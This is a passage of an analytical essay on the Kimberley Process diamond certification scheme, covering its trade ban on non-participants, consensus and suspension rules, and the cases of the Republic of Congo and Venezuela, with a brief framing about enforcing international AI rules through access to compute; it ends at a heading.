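# Kimberley Process suspensions, the consensus rule and lessons for enforcing AI rules through compute access

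## How diamond certification controls access to the market

The Kimberley Process is a certification scheme for rough diamonds, in force since 2003. Its member governments certify that their rough diamond exports contain no conflict diamonds (broadly, those that fund rebel wars), and they trade rough diamonds only with one another. A country outside the scheme therefore cannot legally sell them to any member, and the big buyers are all members. This exclusion gives the scheme its leverage, since it has no court and levies no fines.

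During the 1990s armed groups in Angola, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of the Congo fought over diamond fields and sold the stones to pay for the fighting. The U.S. Congress, in its *Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003), put the toll of these wars at roughly 3.7 million dead, with more than 6.5 million people driven from their homes within a decade. (Those are findings in a statute rather than a demographic study, and they cover everyone who died in the wars, whatever paid for the weapons.)

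The UN Security Council first tried embargoes, imposing sanctions on the Angolan rebel movement UNITA in 1998. In March 2000, UN investigators led by the Canadian diplomat Robert Fowler described how UNITA had continued to sell its diamonds abroad. Rough diamonds are small and valuable, and even willing buyers can't comply with an embargo if they can't tell where a stone came from. The Council's later measure on Sierra Leone began to address this problem by requiring states to refuse that country's rough diamonds unless they came with a certificate of origin.

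The Kimberley Process extended that idea to everybody. In May 2000 the South African government called a meeting in the town of Kimberley, and 30 months of negotiation followed, according to the NGO IMPACT's *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2013). The UN General Assembly backed the effort in December 2000, ministers launched the scheme at Interlaken in Switzerland on 5 November 2002, and it came into force on 1 January 2003. The motives were commercial as well as humanitarian. Congress warned of a consumer backlash against all diamonds, which would have hurt countries such as Botswana and Namibia that had no part in the wars. Producers of conflict-free stones needed a way to set them apart, which probably helps explain why they accepted limits on whom they could trade with.

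The negotiators settled on a narrow definition of conflict diamonds. The founding text of the Kimberley Process defines them as "rough diamonds used by rebel movements or their allies to finance conflict" that is "aimed at undermining legitimate governments", and ties the term to UN resolutions. The definition excludes diamonds that a government uses to fund its own war, and those from mines where its soldiers beat and rob miners. Congress, in its findings, had blamed both "rebels and state actors". The trade magazine JCK reported that an attempt to widen the definition failed at the scheme's annual meeting in November 2025.

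The scheme is also limited to rough diamonds, meaning stones that are unworked or have only been sawn, cleaved or given a first crude shape. Once a stone is polished, the scheme no longer applies to it.

### From the mine to the importer

Suppose a dealer in Sierra Leone wants to send a parcel of rough diamonds to Antwerp. Sierra Leone should already have internal controls that keep conflict diamonds out of its exports. The European Commission (2002) described these as controls over production and transport from the mine to the point of export. The founding text leaves most of their design to each government because mining methods and institutions differ. An annex recommends, for instance, that cash purchases go through official banks and that governments tell the others where they suspect rebels are mining.

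The exporting authority, which the government designates, must then check the parcel. The World Diamond Council explains in *Kimberley Process* that the country where a stone is mined issues its first certificate, and that the authority there must establish that the stone has no link to conflict. This check is decisive because officials further along the chain mostly see a sealed box and a piece of paper.

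Each diamond shipment must have a tamper-resistant container and a Kimberley Process certificate. The certificate must resist forgery and carry a unique number with the country's code. It lists the dates of issue and expiry, the issuing authority, the exporter and importer, the number of parcels, the weight in carats and the value in US dollars. It also includes a standard statement that the diamonds "have been handled in accordance with" the scheme's provisions.

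Officials in Antwerp inspect the seal and the certificate, and should turn away any shipment without a valid certificate. The original certificate must stay accessible for three years. If the shipment passes inspection, the importing side sends the authority in Sierra Leone a confirmation of receipt with at least the certificate number, the number of parcels, the weight and the details of both traders. The exporting authority can compare this confirmation with its own records. If it certified 1,000 carats and Antwerp received 1,500, somebody has added stones on the way or made a mistake. Participants also exchange statistics on production, imports and exports, so they can make the same comparison for whole countries.

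Controls are looser once the stones reach Antwerp. The buyer there may mix them with stones from Botswana and Angola and send the parcel on to India. The new shipment needs a new European certificate, but the certificate has to name the country of origin only if all the stones share one. The Indian importer of a mixed parcel therefore learns which participant shipped it last but may learn nothing about where the stones were mined. He relies on the re-exporting country having let in only certified stones. Between import and re-export, governments rely on a voluntary industry system of warranties, which independent auditors are supposed to verify company by company. Because the certificate covers a whole shipment, the history of any single stone in it can be hard to trace.

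### The ban on trade with non-participants

Under the founding text, each participant (a state or regional bloc admitted to the scheme) should ensure that no rough diamonds are imported from or exported to a non-participant. Without this rule, the paperwork would matter little, because dealers could trade with countries that don't require it.

The clause's import and export bans hurt different countries. Under the import ban, a producer outside the scheme loses its customers, so a mining country such as Botswana would suffer at once if it stayed out. India, with its large cutting and polishing industry, would be more exposed to the export ban, which cuts off an outside buyer's supply. Joining is voluntary and open to any country that is willing and able to meet the requirements, but a country that stays out loses more trade each time one of its trading partners joins.

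The cost of being excluded from the Kimberley Process depends on how much of the diamond market its participants cover. The Kimberley Process claims on its website that its members account for about 99.8% of the world's production of rough diamonds. That figure dates from a time when there were 56 participants, and it measures mining, while the participants' share of the world's buying matters more to an excluded producer. Still, the participants include all the major importing countries as well as the major producers, so the legal market left to an outsider is certainly small.

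The market outside the scheme isn't empty, though, because the clause barring trade with non-participants governs only what participants do at their own borders. If an excluded producer sells its stones to a neighbour that never joined, no one has broken the scheme's rules. Stones polished in that neighbouring country can then go to New York or Dubai, because polished diamonds need no certificate. Congress anticipated this in the Clean Diamond Trade Act, which requires the President to report every year on any evidence that people are cutting rough diamonds to get round the scheme. The other way round the ban is to smuggle the stones into a participant country and obtain a certificate there, which breaks the rules but requires only one weak authority.

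### How a political text binds a trader

The certification scheme is set out in a text with no legal force of its own. The governments that drew it up "recommend" its provisions and state what each participant "should" do. The Kimberley Process page *Find answers to the big challenges we face* says that the scheme is not an international agreement in law and works through the national legislation of its participants. *The Kimberley Process*, by the Antwerp diamond trade's own body, AWDC, likewise says that countries are free to join, but those that do must put the minimum requirements (the controls on certificates, trade and statistics) into their own law.

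A diamond dealer in New York is bound by the Clean Diamond Trade Act, which President Bush signed in April 2003, rather than by the Kimberley Process itself. The Act directs the President to prohibit the import or export of any rough diamond, "from whatever source", that has not come through the scheme's controls. A violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10,000. If the violation is wilful, a court can impose a fine of up to $50,000 and sentence an individual to up to ten years in prison. Customs officers can also seize the stones.

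The Act also shows how a decision made at a diplomatic meeting takes effect at the border. Under the Act, a participant is any state or bloc the Secretary of State identifies as one. When Uzbekistan joined, the U.S. Department of State added it to the countries eligible for trade in its *List of Participating Countries and Entities in the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2025), the first revision since April 2022. Removing a country also requires changing the list, so if the scheme expelled one, American importers could lawfully keep buying from it until the State Department revised the list.

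Congress also let the President exempt a country from the ban for up to a year at a time, either because it is taking effective steps to implement the scheme or because he judges the exemption to be in the national interest. The executive order that put the Act into effect, reprinted in the U.S. Code under *Clean Diamond Trade*, defines "the scheme" as it stood on 25 April 2003, so later changes to the Kimberley text don't automatically become part of the order.

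The European Union implemented the scheme by regulation and left each member state to set its own penalties. National law makes the ban enforceable, but how well it works depends on dozens of separate customs services, some of them in very poor countries.

### The trade waiver

Refusing to trade with outsiders is hard to reconcile with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). An Associated Press report carried by JCK at the time explained that a WTO member must offer all its trading partners the same conditions and can't refuse goods from one country that it accepts from another. Rediff (2003) reported that eleven countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Sierra Leone, therefore asked for an exemption. They wanted relief from three rules, which require equal treatment of trading partners, prohibit bans and quotas, and require members to apply any such restrictions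 without discrimination.

The WTO's General Council granted the waiver on 15 May 2003 and backdated it to the start of the year. According to the White House's *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003), it covers measures that are consistent with the scheme and necessary to prohibit trade in rough diamonds with non-participants. It applies to the countries that requested it and to any other WTO member that gives notice. The waiver allows these bans but does not require them. On these terms, it does not cover a participant's ban on another participant's diamonds, which would need some other legal ground.

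The waiver is temporary, and members have had to renew it repeatedly. The first term ran to the end of 2006, and later terms ran to the end of 2012, 2018 and 2024. Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) lists the latest renewal request for decision at the General Council of 16–17 December 2024, only two weeks before the old term ran out. The Council agreed, and the current waiver lasts until 31 December 2030, according to the WTO agenda that Kanth (2025) reproduced in *WTO*.

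A lapse could have ended the American ban, because the Clean Diamond Trade Act stays in effect only while the President certifies that either a WTO waiver or a binding Security Council decision is in place. The scheme would then have stopped restricting diamond imports into a country that, according to Congress in 2003, bought most of the world's diamonds.

### Who belongs to the scheme

In 2026 the scheme has 60 participants representing 86 countries, according to *The Kimberley Process*, a page by the Indian exporters' council GJEPC for this year's annual meeting. The numbers differ because the European Union, represented by the European Commission, counts as one participant for its 27 member states. Uzbekistan was the sixtieth participant to join.

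Industry and civil society are observers. The World Diamond Council represents the trade, and a Civil Society Coalition brings together NGOs, including groups from mining countries. Observers attend the meetings and help with monitoring, but only the participants make decisions, by consensus.

Participants are supposed to elect a Chair at the end of each Plenary, the annual decision-making meeting, to preside over the scheme until the next Plenary closes. The post normally changes hands every year, but the United Arab Emirates held it in 2024 and stayed on as "custodian" for 2025, in the words of a draft resolution before the UN General Assembly, *Los diamantes como factor que contribuye a los conflictos* (2025). JCK reported that the November 2025 Plenary in Dubai ended without choosing a Chair for 2026. India has since taken over, and the British delegate welcomed it to the post, according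 to a United Nations transcript. This year's Plenary is in New Delhi.

The Chair has little institutional support. The scheme ran for two decades without a permanent secretariat, and the one it now has, in Gaborone, Botswana, depends on voluntary contributions. The UN General Assembly passes resolutions supporting the scheme, but these are non-binding, as Arab News noted in *UAE leads UN resolution on conflict-free diamond trade* (2025). The participants' final recourse against a country that breaks the rules is to stop trading with it.

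### Compute as another point of control

If governments agreed on rules for artificial intelligence, they might enforce them by cutting off a rule-breaker's access to compute, much as participants in the Kimberley Process can cut off a country's access to diamond buyers. Compute is the processing power, chiefly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Members of such an arrangement might not carry out the threat against one of their own, and the cut-off might not hold if they did. The Kimberley Process has faced both problems for more than twenty years.

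## The written rules on consensus, suspension and return

The founding text, which participants call the core document, covers decisions and compliance in Section VI, "Administrative Matters". None of the section's 21 short paragraphs provides for expelling a country.

Under paragraph 5 of the Kimberley Process core document, participants "are to reach decisions by consensus", and if that proves impossible the Chair "is to conduct consultations". The paragraph sets no deadline for the consultations and provides no fallback vote, so a proposal fails if the consultations do not produce consensus.

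Under paragraph 8, an applicant must be "willing and able" to fulfil the requirements. The drafters didn't settle who should judge whether a country still met this test after joining, or what should happen if it didn't.

The written rules did provide for checks. A participant that suspects another of breaking the rules can tell the Chair, who must inform all the others without delay and "enter into dialogue on how to address it". On the Chair's recommendation, the Plenary can also ask the country for more information, or propose a review mission if there are "credible indications of significant non-compliance". A mission needs the consent of the country concerned, which must also agree to the team's size, terms of reference and timetable. An accused government can therefore keep the inspectors out, or let them in and have a say in what they examine. The team sends its report to the Chair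 and the government within three weeks, and the report then goes on a part of the website closed to the public.

The participants later added routine review visits, which also depend on an invitation. By October 2006, Croatia, Indonesia and Venezuela had not invited one. According to the World Diamond Council's *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process*, the Chair, rather than the Plenary, now decides whether to propose an ad hoc mission, on the advice of the scheme's monitoring group. This should save time when a government is willing to receive a mission, because the Chair can act between annual meetings.

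### Who can object

The participants defined consensus in 2003, in Rule 42 of the Kimberley Process' *Rules of Procedure of Meetings of the Plenary*. It means that no participant present when the decision is due "expresses a formal objection". A delegation can criticise a proposal and still let it pass, which makes agreement easier than if every government had to vote yes. But a single formal objection blocks a decision, and the objector doesn't have to give a reason.

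On a plain reading of Rule 42, the accused country can object to its own suspension, because the rule covers all participants present and makes no exception for the one under discussion. An ally can object instead if the country would rather not be seen defending itself. But because the rule covers only participants who are present, a government that stays away from the meeting can't object there. The Chair can open a debate with only a third of the participants in the room, and the 2003 rules set no higher number for taking a decision.

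A single participant can also obstruct a case before it comes to a decision. Suppose evidence of smuggling emerges in February and the Plenary isn't due until November. A participant can request a special session, but a third of the participants must support the request, and any other participant can block the session by opposing it within 14 working days. The rules don't exclude the accused country from doing this either. At the Plenary, any participant or observer can propose an agenda item, but the Plenary has to adopt the agenda, presumably also by consensus. The Plenary can't consider a document circulated less than three weeks before the meeting unless it makes an exception.

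Rule 43 also lets any participant, including the accused country, ask the Plenary to split a proposal and decide on each part separately. The accused government could then accept the paragraphs that offer it technical help and object to the one that halts its exports.

Observers can speak and submit proposals, but they have no power to object. NGOs can therefore bring a case before the Plenary, but a single government can block it.

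The 2003 rules allow for a country losing its place but contain no procedure for ending its participation. Under Rule 18, the Plenary chooses a new Chair if the country holding the post "ceases to be a Participant".

### How participants gave themselves a power to exclude

The first exclusions came before there were detailed rules. Many of the countries that had signed up in 2002 hadn't put the required controls in place by January 2003. The others gave them six more months, and by 31 July had removed 20 countries from the membership list. Lebanon stayed on it by mistake because nobody noticed for several months that its implementing law hadn't been signed. The participants removed it in April 2004 and readmitted it in September 2005, after the law had been signed. None of these countries had met the entry test, so removing them was closer to correcting the list than to punishing an established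 member.

In July 2004 the participants removed the Republic of Congo for misusing its certificates, relying on the brief dispute provisions of Section VI. Later that year, at the Plenary in Gatineau, Canada, they revised the terms of reference of the Participation Committee, a body of governments, industry and NGOs that the Plenary had set up in 2003 to assess applicants. Under its terms of reference, the committee also considers evidence from the monitoring group and judges whether an existing participant still passes the test for joining, which is being willing and able to meet the minimum requirements.

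If the committee finds that a participant no longer qualifies, it must give the Chair its reasons in writing and may add recommendations, but it can't exclude anyone itself. Its successor has a similar advisory role, and the Kimberley Process' *Committee on Participation and Chairmanship* page warns that participants' failure to comply "can lead to their removal". So the power to remove a country is well established in practice, although the core document doesn't provide for it.

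In 2006, during a review of the scheme's first three years, participants discussed a full suspension mechanism, with criteria for using it and a procedure for return, but couldn't agree on one. They were cautious partly because expelling a large producer might create a parallel diamond trade outside the scheme.

Partnership Africa Canada, an NGO that had long pressed for stricter rules, complained in *Killing Kimberley* (2006) that governments on the review committee had "vetoed almost every recommendation that might have tightened or professionalized the system". But the report's revised edition credited the Kimberley Process Plenary that followed in Gaborone with "timely and reasonable measures". The Plenary adopted 46 recommendations and agreed to develop proposals for interim measures, possibly including suspension, in cases of significant non-compliance.

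Two years later the participants adopted guidelines for the Participation Committee on serious non-compliance, and they revised them in 2012. The 2008 Kimberley Process Plenary also endorsed separate rules for readmitting a former participant.

### From a query to a suspension

The 2012 guidelines start with queries to the government, then move to a compliance programme (a plan to fix the faults), and keep suspension as a last resort. The accused country's cooperation matters at almost every step.

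The committee can query a government without its consent, but the government might not answer. According to Kimberley Process summaries of the committee's 2013 calls, the chair reported that Venezuela had not replied to a letter sent three weeks earlier, despite "extensive effort" to get the country to join the call. To see the mines and customs offices itself, the committee needs a review mission, and the government must agree to one.

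The compliance programme depends even more heavily on the government, because only it can change the country's mining and customs controls. Other participants can offer training or money and set deadlines, but a missed deadline doesn't stop trade by itself.

The committee recommends suspension and the participants decide, so the country doesn't have to consent explicitly, only refrain from objecting. But a government that ignored the letters, refused the mission and neglected the programme can still object. The written rules give it no reason not to, though it might choose not to anyway, perhaps because it wants technical help or expects its main customers to turn its diamonds away regardless.

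Indonesia's missing statistics show how slow enforcement can be. Every participant must supply these figures, but late ones are dealt with under separate guidelines from 2005, not as serious non-compliance. In March 2013 the committee learned that Indonesia, South Korea and New Zealand hadn't submitted their figures for the third quarter of 2012, and its chair encouraged them to do so as soon as possible. In November 2021 Indonesia was again failing to report, which nobody disputed, despite regular reminders from two Chairs. According to the Kimberley Process' *Communiqué du Processus de Kimberley* (2021), the Plenary gave it another six months to respond, and the statistics group promised training.

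### Removal, suspension and self-suspension

A country that is removed stops being a participant and loses its seat, its right to object and its legal trade with every participant. It must apply to return. The Kimberley Process' *Admission of new Participants* describes how applicants answer a questionnaire and submit draft legislation to the committee, which can ask for changes or request a review mission. Once satisfied, the committee recommends admission and the Plenary decides by consensus. For countries the scheme has previously excluded, the committee also applies the 2008 rules on readmission.

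A suspended country stops trading certified diamonds but remains a participant. Rule 42 does not take away its right to object, so it can still block the choice of the next Chair or a change to the rules.

Returning from suspension involves many of the same steps as the compliance procedure. The Kimberley Process (2013) reported to the UN that the Central African Republic's government had presented a work plan, which other participants were to help refine and carry out. A review mission would normally follow, but the Plenary judged the country too dangerous for one and kept the suspension in place. A suspended country therefore has to repair its controls, be safe enough for inspectors to visit, and then win a new decision from the other participants, who can still refuse even if it has done everything asked of it.

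Self-suspension is a trading halt that a country announces itself, and its legal basis is much weaker. In April 2013 the Participation Committee agreed that this status, which Venezuela then held, was "not actually provided for in the KP's rules or guidelines". It suggested changing Venezuela's status to an ordinary suspension, which the rules did cover. That November the Plenary kept the term "self-suspension" and told the Chair to make clear on the scheme's website that Venezuela couldn't trade.

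Even then, the terms were inconsistent. The same Kimberley Process report describes Venezuela's step in one place as a voluntary withdrawal from the scheme and in another as a decision to suspend its diamond production. A country that has withdrawn has no seat and must apply to return, while one that has only halted production is still a participant and might think it could restart whenever it liked. The Plenary treated Venezuela as a participant, welcomed its delegation, and required it to host a review mission before it could take part fully again.

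### Decisions by written procedure

Participants can also take decisions between meetings by written procedure, in which the Chair circulates a draft and governments reply in writing. The Plenary adopted the basic text, "Procedures for Preparation and Adoption of Documents/Decisions", in 2010, as the Kimberley Process' *Final Communique 2010 Jerusalem* (2010) records. Participants clarified the written procedure in a 2011 text. In 2013 they used it to admit Mali and to suspend the Central African Republic.

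The Chair's letter announcing that suspension, *Administrative Decision on the Central African Republic* (Nhlapo, 2013), declared that the requirements for approval "have been met" and listed 19 participants that had sent their support. The scheme had 54 participants at the end of that year, so 19 was just over a third. Under the 2003 rules, a request for a special session needs support from the same share of participants and no objections. The written procedure probably also requires a minimum number of supporters and no objections, although the letter lists only the supporters.

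If so, the written procedure is harder to satisfy than Rule 42 in one respect, because some governments have to support a proposal sent by letter, while a proposal at a meeting can pass in silence. The written procedure also closes the gap that Rule 42 leaves for absent countries, since a government can object from its own capital. Everyone at a Plenary would hear an objection, but a written one has to arrive on time, and the Chair decides whether it has. JCK's *The Kimberley Process at War with Itself* describes how two successive Chairs disagreed in early 2011 about a text on Zimbabwe's exports. The first declared it ratified because nobody had objected in time, and his successor reversed this, citing an objection from Namibia that no one else recalled receiving.

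### What happens when participants cannot agree

The default outcome is whatever stays in place when participants cannot agree. Under a consensus rule, it often matters more than how many governments are on each side.

When decisions require consensus, a single objection keeps the current arrangement in place. In a scheme with 60 participants, if one is exporting diamonds from a rebel-held region and 59 want to suspend it, one objection allows the exports to continue. If the country is suspended with no end date and then drives out the rebels and repairs its controls, one objection also keeps the ban in place, even when the other 59 participants want to lift it.

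The accused country's right to object therefore helps it only before the suspension, when it can block the decision alone. Once suspended, it needs consensus to return, so any other participant can keep it out, whether from honest doubt about its controls, a border dispute, or a wish to keep a competitor off the market. Governments that foresee this may hesitate to suspend a country at all, and a government that might otherwise accept a short suspension has good reason to fight it.

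The participants could draft a suspension to end after twelve months unless they renewed it. Those who wanted the ban to continue would then need consensus, and the suspended country could end the ban by objecting to its renewal. The WTO waiver also lapses unless WTO members agree to extend it. An expiry date would make a suspension easier to accept but much harder to sustain, which is a bad trade-off if the country hasn't changed anything in the meantime.

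The default also protects the consensus rule itself. Participants can modify the core document only by consensus, so a country that wants to keep its power to object can block any change to the rule. The scheme's procedures also rest on consensus, according to the Kimberley Process page on its rules committee. The 2013 debate on the decision-making model ended without agreement, so the existing model stayed.

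Changes since 2012 have mostly been to the committees and procedures around the rule. In 2013 the Plenary merged the Participation Committee with the committee that selected Chairs, creating the present Committee on Participation and Chairmanship. In 2021 the Plenary updated the rules of procedure, as the rules committee had proposed, and they now also cover the Intersessional, the scheme's mid-year meeting. Russia has chaired the rules committee since 2007, according to the Kimberley Process' *Working Groups* page. The review that began in 2022 had compliance and governance on its agenda, according to the Kimberley Process' *Ad Hoc Committee for Review and Reforms* page. But the World Diamond Council's *A work in progress* notes that review committees can only advise.

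## The Republic of Congo's removal and Venezuela's self-suspension

The Kimberley Process removed the Republic of Congo in July 2004, five weeks after a review mission left the country and before the scheme had a written procedure for expelling participants. Venezuela stopped reporting its diamond statistics the following year. Other participants sent letters and made diplomatic visits for most of the next three years, until Venezuela announced a halt to its diamond trade. The Republic of Congo returned to the scheme after a little over three years, and Venezuela after more than eight.

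### Certificates without mines

The Republic of Congo mined very few diamonds in 2003, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), across the Congo River, was the world's fifth-largest producer by value. Victor Kasongo, who headed the DRC's diamond regulator, complained that stones were "flying out" of his country because the Republic of Congo had lower taxes and laxer export controls (Balint-Kurti, *Smuggled African diamonds entering market through UAE and Switzerland, investigators say*).

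Congo joined the scheme in 2003 on the basis of its paperwork. Global Witness, a London NGO that campaigned on conflict diamonds, explained that the membership criteria covered only whether a country had the required regulations, not whether it enforced them. The scheme had no systematic monitoring until October 2003, when the Plenary adopted voluntary review visits. In the meantime, Congo could issue certificates, and customs officers elsewhere had few grounds to refuse a shipment that carried one.

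Swiss officials were in that position. Most of Congo's shipments went through Switzerland or the United Arab Emirates, which let the sellers avoid stricter checks in Antwerp, according to the scheme's investigators. In Switzerland, Congo declared gem-quality stones at an average of 98 cents a carat, when the average market price for rough diamonds was $75.90. The Swiss told Balint-Kurti that they knew about the undervaluation and had raised it with the scheme, but couldn't turn away diamonds with correct certificates.

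The quantities were harder to explain than the prices. Congo's certificates covered the export of 5.2 million carats. Africa Confidential's *Caught out* (2004) put the country's output at about 50,000 carats a year and its exports at four to five million, the source of the ratio of roughly 100 to 1. Estimates of output from small diggings in the bush are rough, but even if true output had been ten times higher, Congo would still have been exporting around ten times what it mined.

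With the government's agreement, the scheme sent a review mission to Congo from 31 May to 4 June 2004. It was only the second in the scheme's history, according to Partnership Africa Canada (2005). Abbey Chikane, the chairman of the South African Diamond Board, led the mission. According to Canadian Mining Journal's *Republic of Congo Dropped from ‘Clean’ Diamond List*, its members came from Canada, Israel, the World Diamond Council and Partnership Africa Canada, and they saw no evidence of diamond production.

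The team concluded that almost all of Congo's exports were stones that had entered the country "without any official documentation whatsoever", and it could not guarantee that they were free of conflict diamonds. It didn't trace any parcel to an armed group, but the scheme's rules didn't require it to, because a government that certifies stones of unknown origin fails the minimum requirements.

Congo's explanations were inconsistent. The government told the investigators that all its exports came from Congolese mines. But within days of their departure, Mining Minister Philippe Mvouo told reporters that smugglers were bringing diamonds in and that the borders were difficult to control (Robinson, 2004, *Congo Confirms Cannot Stop Illegal Diamond Trafficking*). Mvouo also maintained his government's "total innocence". But if officials couldn't tell which stones had been smuggled in, they had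 no basis for certifying any of them.

### Who removed Congo, and by what power

On 9 July 2004 the Chair, Tim Martin of Canada, announced that Congo was no longer a participant. The trade news site IDEX Online reported that Martin felt the evidence justified immediate expulsion, and quoted an industry statement supporting "the Chairman's decision". The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1459/2004* (2004), which removed Congo from the EU's own list of participants, also suggests that the decision was the Chair's, since it cites a "Chair's Notice of 9 July 2004" as its reason.

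The core document doesn't let the Chair remove a participant. In its three-year review, the Kimberley Process (2006) described the case as the only time participants had used the formal dispute provisions, but those provide only for dialogue. The Participation Committee couldn't remove a participant either. Canada's ambassador to the United Nations reported in *Letter dated 24 November 2004 from the Permanent Representative of Canada* (Rock, 2004) that the committee's mandate at the time covered only assessing applicants.

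The one loose precedent was the Central African Republic, which the Chair suspended temporarily after a coup in March 2003. The Chair put the matter to the Plenary the following month. A review mission then found the country's controls adequate, and the scheme reinstated it.

Martin's most plausible source of authority was the scheme's published list of countries that "have met the minimum requirements". Chairs had already deleted names from it, including Lebanon's three months earlier. If the list is a statement of fact about who complies, a Chair who learns that a country doesn't comply can correct it. This argument is easier to make about Lebanon, which had never passed its implementing law, than about Congo, which had passed its law and was misusing it. Nobody had agreed beforehand that a Chair could decide alone that a country was misusing its law.

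Congo's government called the decision "arbitrary". Mvouo complained that the Chair had ignored the scheme's rules on mediation, confidentiality and the right to respond. The confidentiality complaint had some merit, since the Associated Press published the mission's confidential findings on the day of the announcement. The complaint about the right to respond is weaker because, according to Martin's statement, quoted in *Congo Suspended From World* (Balint-Kurti, 2004), Congolese authorities had been unable to account for the "massive discrepancy" when the scheme's officials raised it after the mission. Another mining official, Louis-Marie Djama, accused the DRC and other participants of conspiring against his country.

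The timing helped Martin, because Congo could have blocked its own removal at a Plenary, and he acted in July, between meetings. By the time the Plenary met at Gatineau in late October, Congo was off the list and had no right to object. The participants there adopted the annual report that recorded the removal, so they gave their consensus afterwards and without Congo. The Chair's notice had in effect reversed the default, because a government that thought the removal was wrong would now have needed consensus to undo it.

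Martin also had plenty of support. Global Witness praised Canada's leadership. In the British parliament, a Foreign Office minister backed the expulsion and offered to consider technical help so that Congo could eventually return, according to Hansard (2004). The DRC, which stood to regain the export revenue, welcomed the news. A Chair facing a divided membership would have taken a much greater risk by acting this way, because the scheme depends on each government changing its own list of approved trading partners. Even the European Commission, which did not object to the decision, took until 17 August to change its list, more than five weeks after the notice.

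The Gatineau Plenary made a repeat less likely by requiring the Chair to seek the Participation Committee's advice on non-compliance. Rock presented this reform as a lesson from the year's events. It gave later cases a firmer procedure, though a somewhat slower one than Martin had followed.

### What Congo had to change

In September 2004 the Participation Committee set criteria for Congo's return. The government promised to meet them and said it would submit its evidence as soon as possible. The process took another three years.

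Stéphane Chardon, who chaired the working group that handled the readmission, described the requirements to Deibert (2007) in *Blood Diamonds No Longer Congo-Brazzaville's Best Friend*. A country needs a legal framework with import and export controls, must control who issues certificates and on what evidence, and must be able to trace diamonds from the mine to the point of export. Congo had the legal framework in 2003, at least on paper, but it lacked the tracing. Its communication minister, Alain Akouala, said in 2007 that new controls made its diamonds easy to track.

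International experts visited Congo to inspect its controls. Before the 2007 Plenary, Karel Kovanda of the European Commission, which chaired the scheme that year, told Reuters that the visit had revealed significant progress. He said Congo was "almost there" and that the remaining problems were administrative. The Plenary approved Congo's readmission in Brussels that November, according to its communiqué (Kimberley Process, 2007). The inspection made the test for readmission stricter than the one Congo had faced when it first joined. The scheme's three-year review had recommended the same approach for new applicants where appropriate.

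Annie Dunnebacke of Global Witness acknowledged that Congo had come a long way, but told Hennessy, in *Congo's Diamond Industry Let Back Into Kimberly Process*, that borders in the region were porous and customs controls still too weak. Her concerns are compatible with the inspectors' approval, because Congo could stop certifying stones it couldn't trace and still fail to stop smugglers from crossing the river. Congo had also found at least one large buyer while it was excluded. Lebanese customs recorded $156 million of rough diamonds from Congo, according to Global Witness (2005).

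### Venezuela stops answering

Venezuela complied reasonably well at first. In May 2003 three of its ministries issued regulations to bring its diamond industry into line with the scheme. It filed the required trade and production figures for about a year and submitted an annual report in 2004. In January 2005 the government split its mining and energy ministry in two and gave diamonds to a new Ministry of Basic Industry and Mining. Venezuela sent no statistics after the first quarter of that year and no further annual reports, according to Partnership Africa Canada's *Other Facets* (2008), which has the fullest chronology of the case.

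The reorganisation may explain why the letters went unanswered at first, but the government was also changing its policy on mining. Rapaport's *Battleground in Venezuela* reports that President Hugo Chávez's government declared in 2005 that it was ending small-scale mining in the basin of the Caroní River, which covers nearly all of southern Bolívar state and much of the country's diamond territory. The stated reason was environmental, as silt was filling the reservoir behind the country's most important hydroelectric dam. Having announced an end to this mining, the government would have found it awkward to certify the diamonds.

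For two years the scheme's committees sent emails, letters and diplomatic notes to Caracas and asked Venezuelan embassies to pass on their concern. In October 2006 Partnership Africa Canada sent its own investigators. They worked in Caracas, in the mining areas and towns of Bolívar, and across the border in Boa Vista, Brazil, according to Partnership Africa Canada's *Other Facets number 22*. They watched diamond mining around Icabarú and surveyed the dealers in Santa Elena de Uairén, a border town from which most of the stones left the country. Smugglers took the stones into Brazil and on to Guyana, whose official exports had risen steeply. The team also found illicit buyers operating openly in Ciudad Bolívar.

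*The Lost World* estimated Venezuela's diamond production at about 150,000 carats a year, or about 600,000 carats over its four years as a participant. Venezuela officially exported 33,000 carats in that time, about one-eighteenth of the estimated production, and had exported nothing since January 2005.

The estimate is best treated as an order of magnitude. Partnership Africa Canada was campaigning for Venezuela's expulsion, and the later press reports and NGO statements that give the figure of 150,000 carats mostly repeat it rather than confirm it. The official numbers are also unreliable. José Khan, a director of the Venezuelan central bank, said in 2016 that the country had exported around 3,000 carats a month until 2005, according to Reuters' *Venezuela to rejoin global group fighting conflict diamonds* (2016). That would be 36,000 carats a year, more than the official total the NGO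 gave for four years. Whatever the true volume, the investigators had seen people mining and selling diamonds in a country that reported neither production nor exports.

### The visits that never took place

Partnership Africa Canada released its report at the November 2006 Plenary in Gaborone, which called for a review mission to visit Venezuela as soon as possible. The mission needed Venezuela's consent, and Venezuela didn't reply. Over the following year the Participation Committee debated penalties just short of expulsion but couldn't agree on any. Kovanda, then Chair, tried and failed to meet the Venezuelan delegation at the United Nations. According to Partnership Africa Canada, his office also told the NGO that it shouldn't have published its findings.

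An Angolan official, Alberto Fançony, finally made contact with Venezuela by stopping in Caracas on his way to the June 2007 Intersessional in Brussels. He persuaded the vice minister of mines, Iván Hernández, to attend. Hernández told the meeting that Venezuela had produced no diamonds for more than a year, but refused to let a review mission check this, saying it would infringe Venezuela's sovereignty. The Chair commended Venezuela's renewed commitment.

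Before the Plenary that November, Global Witness' *Kimberley Process Must Expel Venezuela* (2007) pointed out that Venezuela was the only participant that hadn't agreed to a review visit. With expulsion under discussion, Venezuela submitted an overdue report, and Kovanda told Reuters that this had "certainly now changed the tone". At the Plenary, African delegations urged Hernández to accept inspectors, telling him that the scheme could help Venezuela repair its controls. He agreed to a visit in the first quarter of 2008. The Plenary also readmitted Congo.

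The scheme assembled a team from Brazil, Angola, the European Commission, India and Namibia, with industry and NGO members, but couldn't get Venezuela to name a date. On 28 March, three days before the quarter ended, the Venezuelan embassy in Angola apologised and proposed a visit between mid-April and mid-June. The scheme chose 6 May. Its officials spent much of April trying to reach Caracas again, but 6 May passed without a reply.

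Partnership Africa Canada called for Venezuela's expulsion in 2006, then softened its position in the hope that engagement would work better. It gave up on engagement after the failed visit. IDEX Online's *NGOs* (2008) reported on 9 June that Partnership Africa Canada and six other groups were demanding Venezuela's immediate expulsion, a little over a week before participants were due to meet in New Delhi.

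### A suspension that nobody had to impose

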